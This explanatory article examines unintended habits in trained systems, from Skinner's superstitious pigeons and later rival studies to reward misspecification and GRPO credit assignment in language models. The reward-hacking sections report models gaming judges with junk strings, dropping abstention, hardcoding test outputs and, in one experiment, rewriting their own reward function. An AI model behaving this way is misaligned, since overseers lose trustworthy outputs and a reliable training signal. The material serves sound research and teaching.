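# Unintended habits in learning systems: accidental reinforcement, misspecified rewards and why the habits last

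## Rewards, policies and unintended habits

An unintended habit is a behaviour that training has made frequent and stable in a learning system, although the designers did not want it. Such habits can appear wherever a process strengthens behaviour according to its results, including in animals working for food, programs that learn a game by trial and error, simulated evolution, and the large language models behind chatbots. In a famous early case, the psychologist B. F. Skinner described in 1948 how hungry pigeons fed on a timer, whatever they did, developed odd repeated movements between deliveries. More recently, language models brought up goblins far more often than anyone wanted.

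These habits have two different causes. In accidental reinforcement, a behaviour happens to come before a success, and training strengthens it along with whatever actually worked. A misspecified reward regularly scores some unwanted behaviour above the wanted one. The two need different repairs, because more data tends to average out a coincidence, while more training on a faulty reward usually makes the habit worse.

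### The learning loop

Suppose a cleaning robot can choose to spin once on the spot before it enters a room, which has no effect on the cleaning. The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions in each situation, usually a probability distribution. Here the policy is just the probability $p$ of spinning, which starts at 0.5. After each room, a sensor gives the robot a *reward*, a number that scores the result, with 1 for a good load of dust and 0 for a poor one. If the reward is 1, training moves the probability of whichever choice the robot made, spinning or not, a tenth of the way towards 1. A reward of 0 leaves the policy unchanged. If the robot spins and the room happens to be dusty, $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If the same thing happens in the next room, $p$ rises to 0.595.

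This is a simple example of reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts and the behaviour that precedes a reward becomes more likely. Real systems replace the single number with a neural network of millions or billions of adjustable parameters, and the reward often comes only after many actions. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) gives the example of a cook who tastes the dish at the end and must then work out which step of the recipe went wrong. Deciding which earlier actions a reward should strengthen is called credit assignment. One standard method is the eligibility trace, a short-lived memory that gives more credit to situations closer in time to the reward. Closeness in time is a reasonable but imperfect clue to causation, so a pointless spin just outside a dusty room also gets some credit.

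In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) makes a modest case for discussing pigeons and neural networks together. He argues that gradual, error-driven adjustment, of the sort that psychologists of conditioning once proposed for animals, drives a surprisingly wide range of modern AI. He also grants that these systems see vastly more data than any human does and use learning algorithms with no known biological implementation. Animal experiments can therefore suggest what to look for in machines, but researchers still have to test the machines themselves.

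A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy during training. For the robot, a rollout is one room. *On-policy learning* means learning only from behaviour that the current policy produces. At $p = 0.95$, an on-policy robot rarely enters a room without spinning, so it gathers little evidence about what happens when it doesn't spin.

### How language models learn from reward

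A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next token, and a rollout is a whole response. Before using any rewards, developers train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how a base model continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and other fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

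Part of that further training is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example outputs token by token. The example specifies what the model should produce at every point. Reinforcement learning is less specific, because it scores a whole response without identifying which part led to the score.

Somebody or something has to supply the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that scores outputs in place of a human judge. The usual training objective treats the difference between two scores as a statement about probability:

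$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A score 1 point higher for A means a 73% chance that a person would pick A. The language model then trains to increase these scores, without further input from the human judges.

*Verifiable-reward training* replaces the reward model with a program that checks each response, for instance against a reference answer in mathematics, and rewards it only if it is verifiably correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) presents this as partly an attempt to stop policies from exploiting the scorer. In the version that *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes, each token receives +1 if the response is correct and −1 if it is incorrect.

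Most such methods then compare each attempt with others at the same problem. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to a problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, as *Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) explains. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts get +0.75 and the failures −0.25. Every token in a correct attempt gets the same +0.75, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a detour that the model later abandoned.

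Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained about this to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He said that a model may take several wrong turns before it reaches the right answer, and that training then reinforces those too. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", because a minute of work yields one number, which training applies to everything in the attempt. A reliable checker makes misspecified reward less likely, but it does little to stop training from reinforcing steps that only happened to come before a right answer.

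### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a policy in a different way. It keeps a population of candidate policies, which may start out random, runs each one in the environment and records its score, called its fitness. It then discards the low scorers (selection), refills the population with altered or recombined copies of the rest (variation), and repeats. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a section of an AI textbook, presents this as one way to search for the policy with the highest expected reward, which is also the aim of reinforcement learning. The method has the same weakness as reinforcement learning, because selection keeps or discards a whole candidate based on its total score. If the best cleaning robot in the population also happens to spin, its descendants spin too. An evolutionary algorithm can even preserve a rule for a situation that never arose in any trial,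 because the rule was part of a policy that did well for other reasons.

### Three tests for an unintended habit

The definition at the start sets three conditions. First, training must have made the behaviour more frequent. If the base model already used a phrase just as often, the phrase comes from the text that model was trained on, not from reward. Second, the behaviour must be stable, meaning that it recurs across many samples and survives further updates. A single strange answer does not count, nor does a behaviour that disappears a few training steps later. Third, the designers must not have wanted the behaviour. If they intended a model to learn to show its working, that habit is not an unintended one.

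One candidate appears in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of models trained to reason at length. It cites studies in which reinforcement learning systematically made a model less likely to abstain, so that it answered even unanswerable questions. This could happen if the checker gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $c$ of being right then scores $2c - 1$ on average, which is better than −1 for any $c$ above zero, so the model never has a reason to abstain. The habit can arise without anyone intending it, because the scoring gives no credit for honest uncertainty.

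The third test can be hard to apply, because designers and users want different things at different times. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the long-windedness of many chat models to raters who, on average, prefer fuller answers to terse ones. The resulting length bias became so common that two automatic evaluations, AlpacaEval and WildBench, added corrections for it. Yet the same textbook praises Starling Beta, a March 2024 model whose answers also grew longer and which climbed ten places on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. According to the textbook, the extra length helped readers in that case. Length is a trait, meaning any measurable feature of behaviour whose frequency can rise or fall in training, and whether it is an unintended habit depends on what the designers wanted.

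### Coincidence and faulty reward

The robot makes the two causes easy to tell apart on paper. Let $q_1$ be the chance of a reward after a spin and $q_0$ the chance without one. The robot spins and collects a reward with probability $p q_1$, and $p$ then rises by $0.1(1-p)$. With probability $(1-p)q_0$ it collects a reward without spinning, and $p$ falls by $0.1p$. Adding the two gives the average change per room:

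$$\Delta p = 0.1\,p(1-p)(q_1 - q_0)$$

Spinning has no effect on the reward, so $q_1 = q_0$ and the average change in $p$ is zero. Individual robots still drift. Five rewards in a row after spins raise $p$ from 0.5 to about 0.70, and nothing in the formula then pulls it back. This is accidental reinforcement, because the reward is correctly specified and its correlation with spinning is due to chance. Another robot with the same program may well drift the other way.

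In a stock illustration from AI teaching, the robot can instead dump its bin on the floor and suck the same dust up again. The sensor counts all dust passing through the intake, including dust the robot has already collected. If dumping raises the chance of a reward from 0.5 to 0.9, then at $p = 0.5$ the probability of dumping rises by one percentage point per room on average, and it keeps rising. Every robot with this sensor moves toward dumping, because the reward is misspecified and the correlation between dumping and reward is systematic.

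Karpathy described a real case in the interview with Patel. A team was training a model on mathematics, with another language model as the judge, when the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". No such string had appeared in the judge's training, and the judge gave it full marks. Luck may well have produced the first "dhdhdhdh", but it took over because the judge rewarded it every time.

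This suggests a rough test, which is to repeat the training with different random numbers. A habit that arose by coincidence should change or vanish from run to run, while one caused by a faulty reward should recur. The test isn't proof, since runs that start from the same base model share that model's tendencies.

Some cases mix the two. A reward model learns from a finite set of human comparisons, in which the better answers will happen to share some irrelevant feature. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from incorrect alternatives that fit equally well. Chance can then determine which alternative a reward model learns. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested this with 25 reward models that scored almost identically on data like their training data. Pairs from different pretraining seeds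 (the random numbers behind the initial training run) disagreed more than half the time when choosing the best of 16 candidate outputs. Policies trained against one of these models became highly tuned to its particular preferences.

From then on chance plays no part. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as a mixture,

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

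where $q$ is how acceptable an answer truly is, $s$ is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to favour, and $\alpha$ is the share of the reward that tracks the real thing. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales, with a smaller $\lambda$ letting the policy move further from its starting point.

In an invented example, $\alpha = 0.7$, so the reward is mostly sound, and two answers start out equally likely. The better one has $q = 0.8$ and $s = 0.2$, for a reward of 0.62. The worse one has $q = 0.6$ and $s = 0.9$, for a reward of 0.69. The worse answer's probability rises from 50% to about 67% with $\lambda = 0.1$, and to about 80% with $\lambda = 0.05$. The policy is training on a misspecified reward, and more rollouts will not correct it. The people who built the reward model introduced the error by accident, and a second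 reward model with a different seed might have exposed it.

### Habits, goals and reward hacking

A system can have a habit without wanting it, as the spinning robot shows. The robot's entire policy is one number. When that number is 0.70, the robot has a habit, but nothing in it could represent a goal.

It is less clear what larger networks learn from reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that even capable systems need not come to pursue reward. He was writing about the common family of methods that adjust a policy directly. In his account, reward shapes whatever computation in the network led up to it. He imagines an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal that is also the only red object around. Training that selects for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things,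 so one cannot tell from the reward record alone which the agent has learned. His other example is evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that aim at it.

Reward hacking is a separate idea, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as a policy finding responses that score highly under the proxy reward, the measurable stand-in for the intended goal, but fail the goal itself. Its examples include padding that pleases a reward model and confident but false answers. A reward hack becomes an unintended habit, caused by a misspecified reward, when training makes it frequent and stable. A hack that appears in only one rollout is not a habit, and the robot's habitual spin is not a hack because it earns no reward.

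Turner wrote a follow-up after readers asked whether widespread reward hacking had refuted him. In it, he distinguishes specification gaming, such as hardcoding the expected outputs of a software test, from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He argues that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function; the model did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials. This result supports his view on reward tampering but doesn't test subtler forms of reward-seeking, for which he concedes there are no data.

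He also withdraws his 2022 argument that a system early in training has learned nothing about reward and so has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He thinks a model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it is aiming for reward. A line such as "to get higher reward, I should do X" might express a real aim, but it might also be loose wording for doing well, or a pattern picked up from text about AI.

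## Skinner's pigeons and the dispute over accidental reinforcement

The classic case of accidental reinforcement comes from Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. Skinner kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight, so that they were always hungry, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach at regular intervals, most often every 15 seconds, and held it there for five seconds, regardless of what the bird did.

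Six of Skinner's eight pigeons developed a movement so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted it. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as though lifting something. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. The other two birds showed no clear habit. Skinner had not seen any of these movements in noticeable strength before the regular feedings began. Once a movement was established, the bird typically repeated it five or six times every 15 seconds.

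### Why a coincidence might repeat itself

Skinner thought the process was simple. Suppose a bird happens to be turning its head to the left when the hopper appears. Food strengthens whatever behaviour it follows, so the bird turns its head a little more often. This makes it more likely to be turning its head when the next food arrives, which strengthens the movement again. Between feedings, the bird also turns its head many times without getting food, and each unrewarded turn weakens the learned behaviour, a process called extinction. On this account, a habit forms when the coincidences strengthen the movement faster than the unrewarded repetitions weaken it.

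A short interval between feedings helps a habit form in two ways. First, the bird is more likely to be doing the same thing as last time when food returns. Skinner imagined photographing a bird a hundred times, always two seconds after the hopper withdrew. The pictures would look much alike, with the bird still near the hopper. A hundred pictures taken after ten seconds would show it all over the cage, doing many different things. Second, a short interval leaves less time for unrewarded repetitions. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and one minute much less so, although he could lengthen the interval once a habit had formed. One bird kept responding at a high rate when he lengthened it to two minutes.

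Skinner watched another bird for many hours while food arrived once a minute. Its habit began as a sharp movement of the head to the left, grew into a turn of the whole body, and ended as a hop from the right foot to the left. He then switched off the clock, so no food came. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. When he restarted the clock, the hop came back. But after he had withheld food until the hop died out a second time and then resumed the feedings, the bird took up walking about the cage and never hopped again. This fits his explanation, since the first food after a restart could coincide with any movement.

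Skinner's evidence was limited, however. Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, point out that the record of this one hopping bird is the only quantitative data in his paper.

### What the rival explanations predict

If Skinner was right, each bird's habit depends on what it happened to be doing when food arrived, so different birds should end up with different habits. Whatever a bird is most often doing when food arrives should become more frequent. An experimenter who changes what the bird does at the start should also be able to change the habit that follows.

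Stimulus substitution is an older idea, from Pavlov's work on conditioning, that a signal that reliably precedes food comes to trigger the same behaviour as food. In Skinner's cage the only signal is the time since the last feeding. Pigeons peck at food, so all of them should start pecking as the next feeding approaches.

The remaining explanation, species-typical food seeking, is that frequent food sets off behaviours the species already uses to look for food. If so, birds of the same species should behave alike, but they should do more than peck, and what they do should vary with the species and the layout of the cage.

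### Convergence on pecking

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure but kept much fuller records. They gave four pigeons free food, every 12 seconds in one phase and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. Each bird had between 72 and 137 daily sessions. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of behaviour as they happened, so the researchers could plot what a bird was doing in each second after a feeding.

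The behaviour fell into two parts. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped their wings, pecked at the floor or stepped along the wall, in a mix that varied between birds. Staddon and Simmelhag called these interim activities. On the 12-second schedule, a single terminal response replaced them six to eight seconds after each feeding and usually continued until the next one. All four birds eventually settled on the same terminal response, pecking at the wall that held the hopper. One started in its first session and another only in its 28th. None replaced it with anything else over the next 45 to 140 sessions.

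The way pecking began is an even bigger problem for Skinner. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than doing anything else. They were also most often doing this when food came, so accidental reinforcement should have strengthened that behavior. One of them, Bird 49, did almost nothing else for seven sessions, then abruptly switched in the eighth to pecking the wall, which it had not done before. In the encyclopedia entry *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, Steele (2019) calls this a direct contradiction of Skinner's account.

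Staddon and Simmelhag also tested whether making food depend on pecking would change the birds' behaviour. They moved two of the trained birds to a schedule that delivered food only if the bird pecked a lighted disc, and trained two new birds on that schedule from the start. The overall pattern of behaviour hardly changed. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that the requirement to peck may mainly determine where a pigeon pecks, and have much less effect on how often.

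Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that Skinner saw such variety because some of the habits he described were interim activities, which can be very striking early in training. In their own first three sessions, the order of behaviours was far more variable than it later became, and three of the four birds had no single terminal response. A short experiment could have ended before the birds converged. Steele notes that Skinner never gave the number of sessions, or how close each movement came to the food. The hopping bird doesn't fit this explanation, though, because it hopped rapidly up to the moment of feeding.

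Stimulus substitution predicts pecking before food, and Staddon and Simmelhag thought it described most of their results. They thought it was insufficient, though, because it did not explain why the birds pecked the wall rather than the feeder, and because researchers in other laboratories had informally observed long-lasting behaviours other than pecking.

### Convergence without pecking

*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reports nine experiments, most with four pigeons each. In the basic version, a bird received food every 15 seconds, 40 times a day for 20 days, in a chamber about 80 cm across. Observers recorded its behaviour every three seconds.

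The first four birds behaved almost identically. After eating, they often circled away from the hopper, then returned to its wall, where they stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts, scratched at it with their feet, swung their necks and bobbed their heads. This pattern appeared within the first two days and included most of the movements that Skinner had listed as separate habits of different birds. Some birds scratched or bobbed more than others, but nearly all showed most of the pattern.

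None of these birds pecked the wall, which counts against stimulus substitution. Timberlake and Lucas then tried to get pigeons to peck. Cutting each feeding to two seconds did not work, but with a different strain of pigeon, one bird in four pecked persistently. When they extended training to 50 sessions, two birds in four came to peck in about a fifth of the observations, though they spent more time on the other wall movements. Pigeons can therefore peck when food is due, but not all of them have to.

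Four more of the experiments bear directly on coincidence.

- **Earlier training.** Timberlake and Lucas rewarded two birds for pecking the wall and two for turning in circles, then switched all four to free food. Each bird began with a frequent movement that should often have coincided with feeding. The trained movements declined rapidly anyway, and the usual wall pattern emerged. The birds that had learned to turn did keep moving about more than the others.
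- **Extinction and restart.** Four birds went 12 sessions without food, until they stood motionless. When the food returned, so did their old wall pattern. Skinner had reported a new habit after a restart, but in one bird only.
- **Real rewards for the habit.** In one condition, food arrived as soon as a bird had stayed near the hopper for three seconds. If occasional coincidences had been maintaining the wall pattern, a dependable reward should have increased it sharply. It did not do so consistently, although one bird may already have been close to its limit.
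- **Penalties for the habit.** For four new birds, being near the hopper cancelled the next feeding. All four developed the wall pattern at first. One kept it up, one soon changed to standing off to the side, and the other two gradually shifted towards circling.

Three of the four birds changed what they did when penalised, so consequences still mattered. But they switched to other behaviours that Timberlake and Lucas had already seen when food was free, not to arbitrary new ones.

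A defender of Skinner could reply that coincidence need not produce variety. Skinner had said that short intervals favour a few standard movements near the hopper, so perhaps the same movement happened to coincide with food for every bird. Timberlake and Lucas answered that the birds would then have to be remarkably alike in their sensitivity to rare accidents, yet barely respond to much more reliable rewards and penalties. They also considered a compromise, in which the shared behaviour appears on its own and accidental rewards then maintain and reshape it. The birds should then grow less alike over time. Timberlake and Lucas had the impression that the birds grew more alike, but they had not measured this precisely.

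### Food seeking in other settings and species

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that free food had triggered parts of the pigeon's ordinary feeding behaviour. If so, a more natural arrangement should produce more recognisable foraging, so they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds walked around it with their heads down, much as pigeons do when they search the ground for seed. The other two still spent a lot of time stepping and bobbing at a wall, even though no food came from it.

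*Superstition revisited* (Fernandez and Timberlake, 2020) extended the comparison to other birds in four experiments, all with food delivered at fixed times. The first compared male and female pigeons, and its results supported the disparity between the patterns that earlier researchers had reported. The others used roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. Individual birds did not develop habits of their own in any of them. According to Ingvarsson and Fernandez, the doves behaved much like pigeons, while the chickens almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when foraging.

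The chickens are probably the best evidence for the food-seeking account, because a similar feeding schedule produced different behaviour in a different species. Coincidence does not explain why all the chickens scratched and all the doves stepped and bobbed. But nobody has shown what the pigeons' wall pattern is for, which weakens the account. Timberlake and Lucas noticed that it resembles the way young pigeons beg for food, but they left the question open and conceded that their general view might be difficult to prove. The account is also harder to refute than one that predicts pecking, because it allows any part of a bird's feeding repertoire.

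### How much is left for coincidence

The dispute was also about whether food strengthens a movement just by following it. *Predictable Peckers*, a letter to the psychology magazine APS Observer, argues that it does not. The letter cites experiments that added free rewards until reward was equally likely with or without the response. Reward still followed the response as often as before, but the response did not develop reliably. This matches the average result for the spinning robot.

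Researchers disagree about how well an established habit survives once rewards no longer depend on it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez report that pigeons trained to peck a disc for food often stopped almost entirely once the food came regardless of pecking. Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, describe pecking as typically continuing at a reduced level. In people, superstitious behaviour seems uncommon when rewards don't depend on actions. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite an experiment by Ono in which 20 students had three levers and received rewards regardless of what they did. Only three developed consistent superstitious behaviour.

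Eldridge and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which gives Skinner some of his best support. They tracked the heads of three pigeons with cameras. When food was free, all three developed the familiar movements along the feeder wall. The researchers then made food depend on an arbitrary act, raising the head into an invisible 3 cm sphere near the back of the chamber. Finally, they made the food free again for 20 to 33 sessions. The wall movements returned, but the birds now usually headed towards the sphere just after eating and came back to the wall before the next feeding. Two of the three did this very consistently.

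Eldridge and colleagues suggested that the food was accidentally maintaining the whole sequence, including the useless trip at the start. They also noticed that, although the food came regardless of what a bird did, a bird standing near the hopper when it opened got food sooner and had longer to eat. Just after a meal, a bird has no such reason to be near the hopper, which leaves more room for a leftover habit.

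Free food organised the pigeons' behaviour into sequences that Staddon and Simmelhag found very rigid. But most of the actions in those sequences were already in the birds' repertoire, and the trip to the sphere lasted only after deliberate training had established it. The wall pattern recurred in bird after bird, although the clock was not set to reward any movement over another. A habit that recurs when training is repeated is therefore not always evidence of a faulty reward.

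## Why reward strengthens everything that accompanies success

The pigeons already made most of these movements before entering the cage, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the food. A learner whose policy is just a list of probabilities is much simpler, and a few lines of algebra show how reward changes those probabilities.

### The covariance rule

Suppose a policy gives each possible answer $y$ to a problem a probability $p(y)$, and each answer earns a reward $r(y)$. One update multiplies every probability by $e^{\eta r(y)}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It then divides them all by the same number so that they still add up to 1:

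$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{\eta r(y')}}$$

When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta r}$ is close to $1 + \eta r$, and the denominator is close to $1 + \eta\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. The new probability is then approximately

$$p'(y) \approx p(y)\,[1 + \eta\,(r(y) - \bar r)]$$

so answers gain if they score above average and lose if they score below it.

Now give each answer a trait score $z(y)$, such as 1 if it contains a certain phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The average trait level $T$ is then the share of answers that contain the phrase. Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

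$$\Delta T \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)\,z(y) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, z)$$

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. For a yes-or-no trait with frequency $f$, the covariance between the trait and reward equals $f(1-f)$ times the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. With a learning rate of 0.1, this is the formula for the spinning robot.

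Suppose a model writes "let me check" in 40% of its answers to a maths problem. Of all its answers, 30% contain the phrase and are correct, 10% contain it and are wrong, 20% are correct without it, and 40% are wrong without it. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The covariance between the phrase and the reward is $0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.1$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the rule predicts that one update raises the phrase from 40% to 41% of answers. The exact formula gives 40.999%.

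The update rule contains no term for causation. Perhaps writing "let me check" leads the model to catch its mistakes. Or perhaps the model tends to write it after recognising a familiar method, and that method produces the right answer. Either way, the update raises the phrase's probability by one percentage point. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by having the model answer with and without the phrase, but the update makes no such comparison.

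### The Price equation

Evolutionary biology has a close counterpart, which George Price published in 1970. As *The virial theorem and the Price equation* (2023) states it, with $w$ for fitness and bars for averages,

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance term measures selection, the change that comes from some groups leaving more descendants than others. The other term measures transmission, the change in the trait between parents and offspring.

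*The virial theorem and the Price equation* describes a trait that covaries positively with fitness as "beneficial", which is true only in the sense that the two go together. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) points out that the trait could be anything, including eye colour, and may be entirely neutral.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the same equation for a model in training. They treat the model's possible outputs as the population and define an output's fitness as its probability after an update divided by its probability before. If a trait belongs to the text itself, transmission is zero, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. They call the spread of a trait that the reward does not explicitly target "trait hitchhiking", after the way a neutral gene variant can spread alongside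 a useful one.

The opening illustration, the long-tailed widowbird, is less convincing. Males whose tails a researcher had lengthened won more mates, so tail length looks like a cause of mating success, not just something that accompanied it. Eye colour is a clearer example of a trait that only accompanies success.

*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) describes the Price equation as an accounting relation rather than an independent law of change. The equation holds regardless of why the probabilities changed, so it cannot predict anything until someone specifies the fitnesses. The exponential update specifies them by making each answer's growth depend on its reward.

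### A small advantage over many updates

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs contain a rhetorical flourish, and a misspecified reward gives those outputs 0.1 more than every other output. The odds of the flourish are the frequency of outputs with it divided by the frequency of outputs without it. With a learning rate of 1, each update multiplies these odds by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105, so their natural logarithm, the log-odds, rises by 0.1. The log-odds start at $\ln(0.02/0.98) \approx -3.89$ and reach zero when half the outputs contain the flourish, which takes about 39 updates.

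| Updates | Outputs with the flourish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 30 | 29% |
| 39 | 50% |
| 60 | 89% |
| 78 | 98% |

The start is easy to miss because the first update adds only 0.2 percentage points. A reader would expect to find the flourish 20 times in 1,000 outputs before the update and 22 times in 1,000 after it. Around the halfway mark, one update adds about 2.5 points.

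Starting from a lower frequency delays the flourish less than one might expect. If it began in 0.02% of outputs, a hundred times fewer, it would still reach half after about 85 updates. The flourish must have some chance of occurring, since multiplying a zero probability leaves it at zero. But training runs can be very large. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model built for coding and reasoning, reports more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks of reinforcement learning. In a run that size, a trait present in 0.02% of outputs would appear about 20,000 times even if it never became more common.

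*Physics of RL* examines a similar trade-off in a toy model of reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to obtain reward. In the model, such reasoning can start out rarer than rival habits and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales. The result would make sense if reasoning about reward helps a little on every task while rival habits help on only a few. It is still only a hypothesis about real models.

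The figure of 39 updates also depends on the form of the update. According to *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, some policy-gradient methods, which follow the slope of the expected reward, behave like the exponential rule. One exception is a learner that stores the log-odds as a single adjustable number and follows the slope directly. Each update then raises the log-odds by $0.1f(1-f)$ instead of 0.1, which is a much smaller step when the flourish is rare. At the same nominal learning rate, the flourish still becomes more common, but it needs about 570 updates to reach half of outputs.

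### A coincidence among eight answers

Those calculations use true averages over everything the model might produce. Real training sees only a sample, and this is where accidental reinforcement enters.

In its standard form, which *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) sets out, GRPO not only subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ from each reward $R_i$ but also divides the result by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of spread:

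$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

The result $A_i$ is the answer's *advantage*, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose four of eight answers pass, earning 1 each, and four fail, earning 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so every passing answer has an advantage of +1 and every failing answer −1. One of the eight contains a verbal tic, say an unnecessary "voilà", which has nothing to do with passing. That answer is as likely to pass as to fail, and the expected push on the tic is

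$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0$$

The true covariance between "voilà" and reward is zero, but training uses the covariance in this sample, which is either $+1/16$ or $-1/16$, so the actual push is never zero.

The strength of accidental reinforcement depends on how hard the problem is. If only one answer in eight passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65, while each failure gets about −0.38. A tic is less likely to appear in the successful answer, but when it does, the push is seven times as strong as from a failure. The expected push is still zero. If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so there is no push.

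Over many updates, chance pushes partly cancel. After 100 independent pushes of equal size, the typical net movement is only about 10 pushes in either direction. A systematic advantage a tenth as large as each push would also move the trait by 10 pushes' worth over 100 updates. Over 10,000 updates, it would move the trait by 1,000 pushes' worth, compared with a typical 100 from chance. A coincidence is therefore more likely to leave a lasting habit if the policy reaches fixation, meaning it stops trying the alternatives, before later pushes can undo the early ones.

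### One score for every token

GRPO can reinforce the tic because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that all tokens share the same advantage whenever reward depends only on the finished output and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

The version of GRPO in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* also averages over the length of each answer. With an advantage of −1, each token in a failed 200-token answer gets a weight of $-1/200$, while each token in a failed 2,000-token answer gets only $-1/2000$. Padding an answer therefore weakens the penalty on every part of it if the answer is wrong, and the gain if it is right. Even a perfectly accurate checker would not remove this effect, because the averaging causes it.

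### What better estimates can repair

A baseline is a reference score, such as the group mean, that training subtracts from each reward. Subtracting the same number from every reward for a problem does not change the covariance, because the differences between answers stay the same, but it does reduce sampling noise. Without a baseline, a tic would receive +1 almost every time it appeared in an answer to an easy problem, because most answers to that problem pass. Comparing answers to the same problem removes this effect, but it does not separate the tic from the good reasoning in the same answer.

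Larger batches, meaning more answers per update, reduce the effect of coincidence. If an update averages over 100 groups of eight answers, each with one "voilà", the typical average push falls from 1 to about 0.1. With 10,000 groups, it falls to about 0.01. A true reward advantage of 0.1 stays at 0.1, so larger batches only make its direction clearer. They also don't remove a phrase that reliably accompanies good reasoning. A very rare tic may appear only once or twice even in a large batch, too few times for averaging to help much.

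A more direct remedy is to credit each part of an answer separately. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) surveys several such methods. SPO cuts an answer into segments and gives each its own advantage, SCRL scores the parts that answer checkable subproblems, and GRPO-λ adapts the eligibility trace. For agents doing long tasks, *DRACO* (2026) gives each step its own advantage, shared by all the step's tokens.

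Whether scoring each step separately helps depends on where the scores come from. If a developer rates a step by how often it appears in successful answers, a useless step that usually accompanies a useful one will get a good rating, so the original problem returns on a smaller scale. To find out what a step contributes, the developer has to compare attempts that include it with otherwise similar attempts that do not.

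Some methods can weaken the push on a bad token but cannot reverse it. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) redistributes an answer's advantage using weights that are always positive and average 1. In a hypothetical answer with three equal parts, the weights might be 2.0 for the key step, 0.9 for the working and 0.1 for the tic. If the answer's advantage is +1, the push on the tic falls from 1 to 0.1, but training still reinforces the tic in every successful answer.

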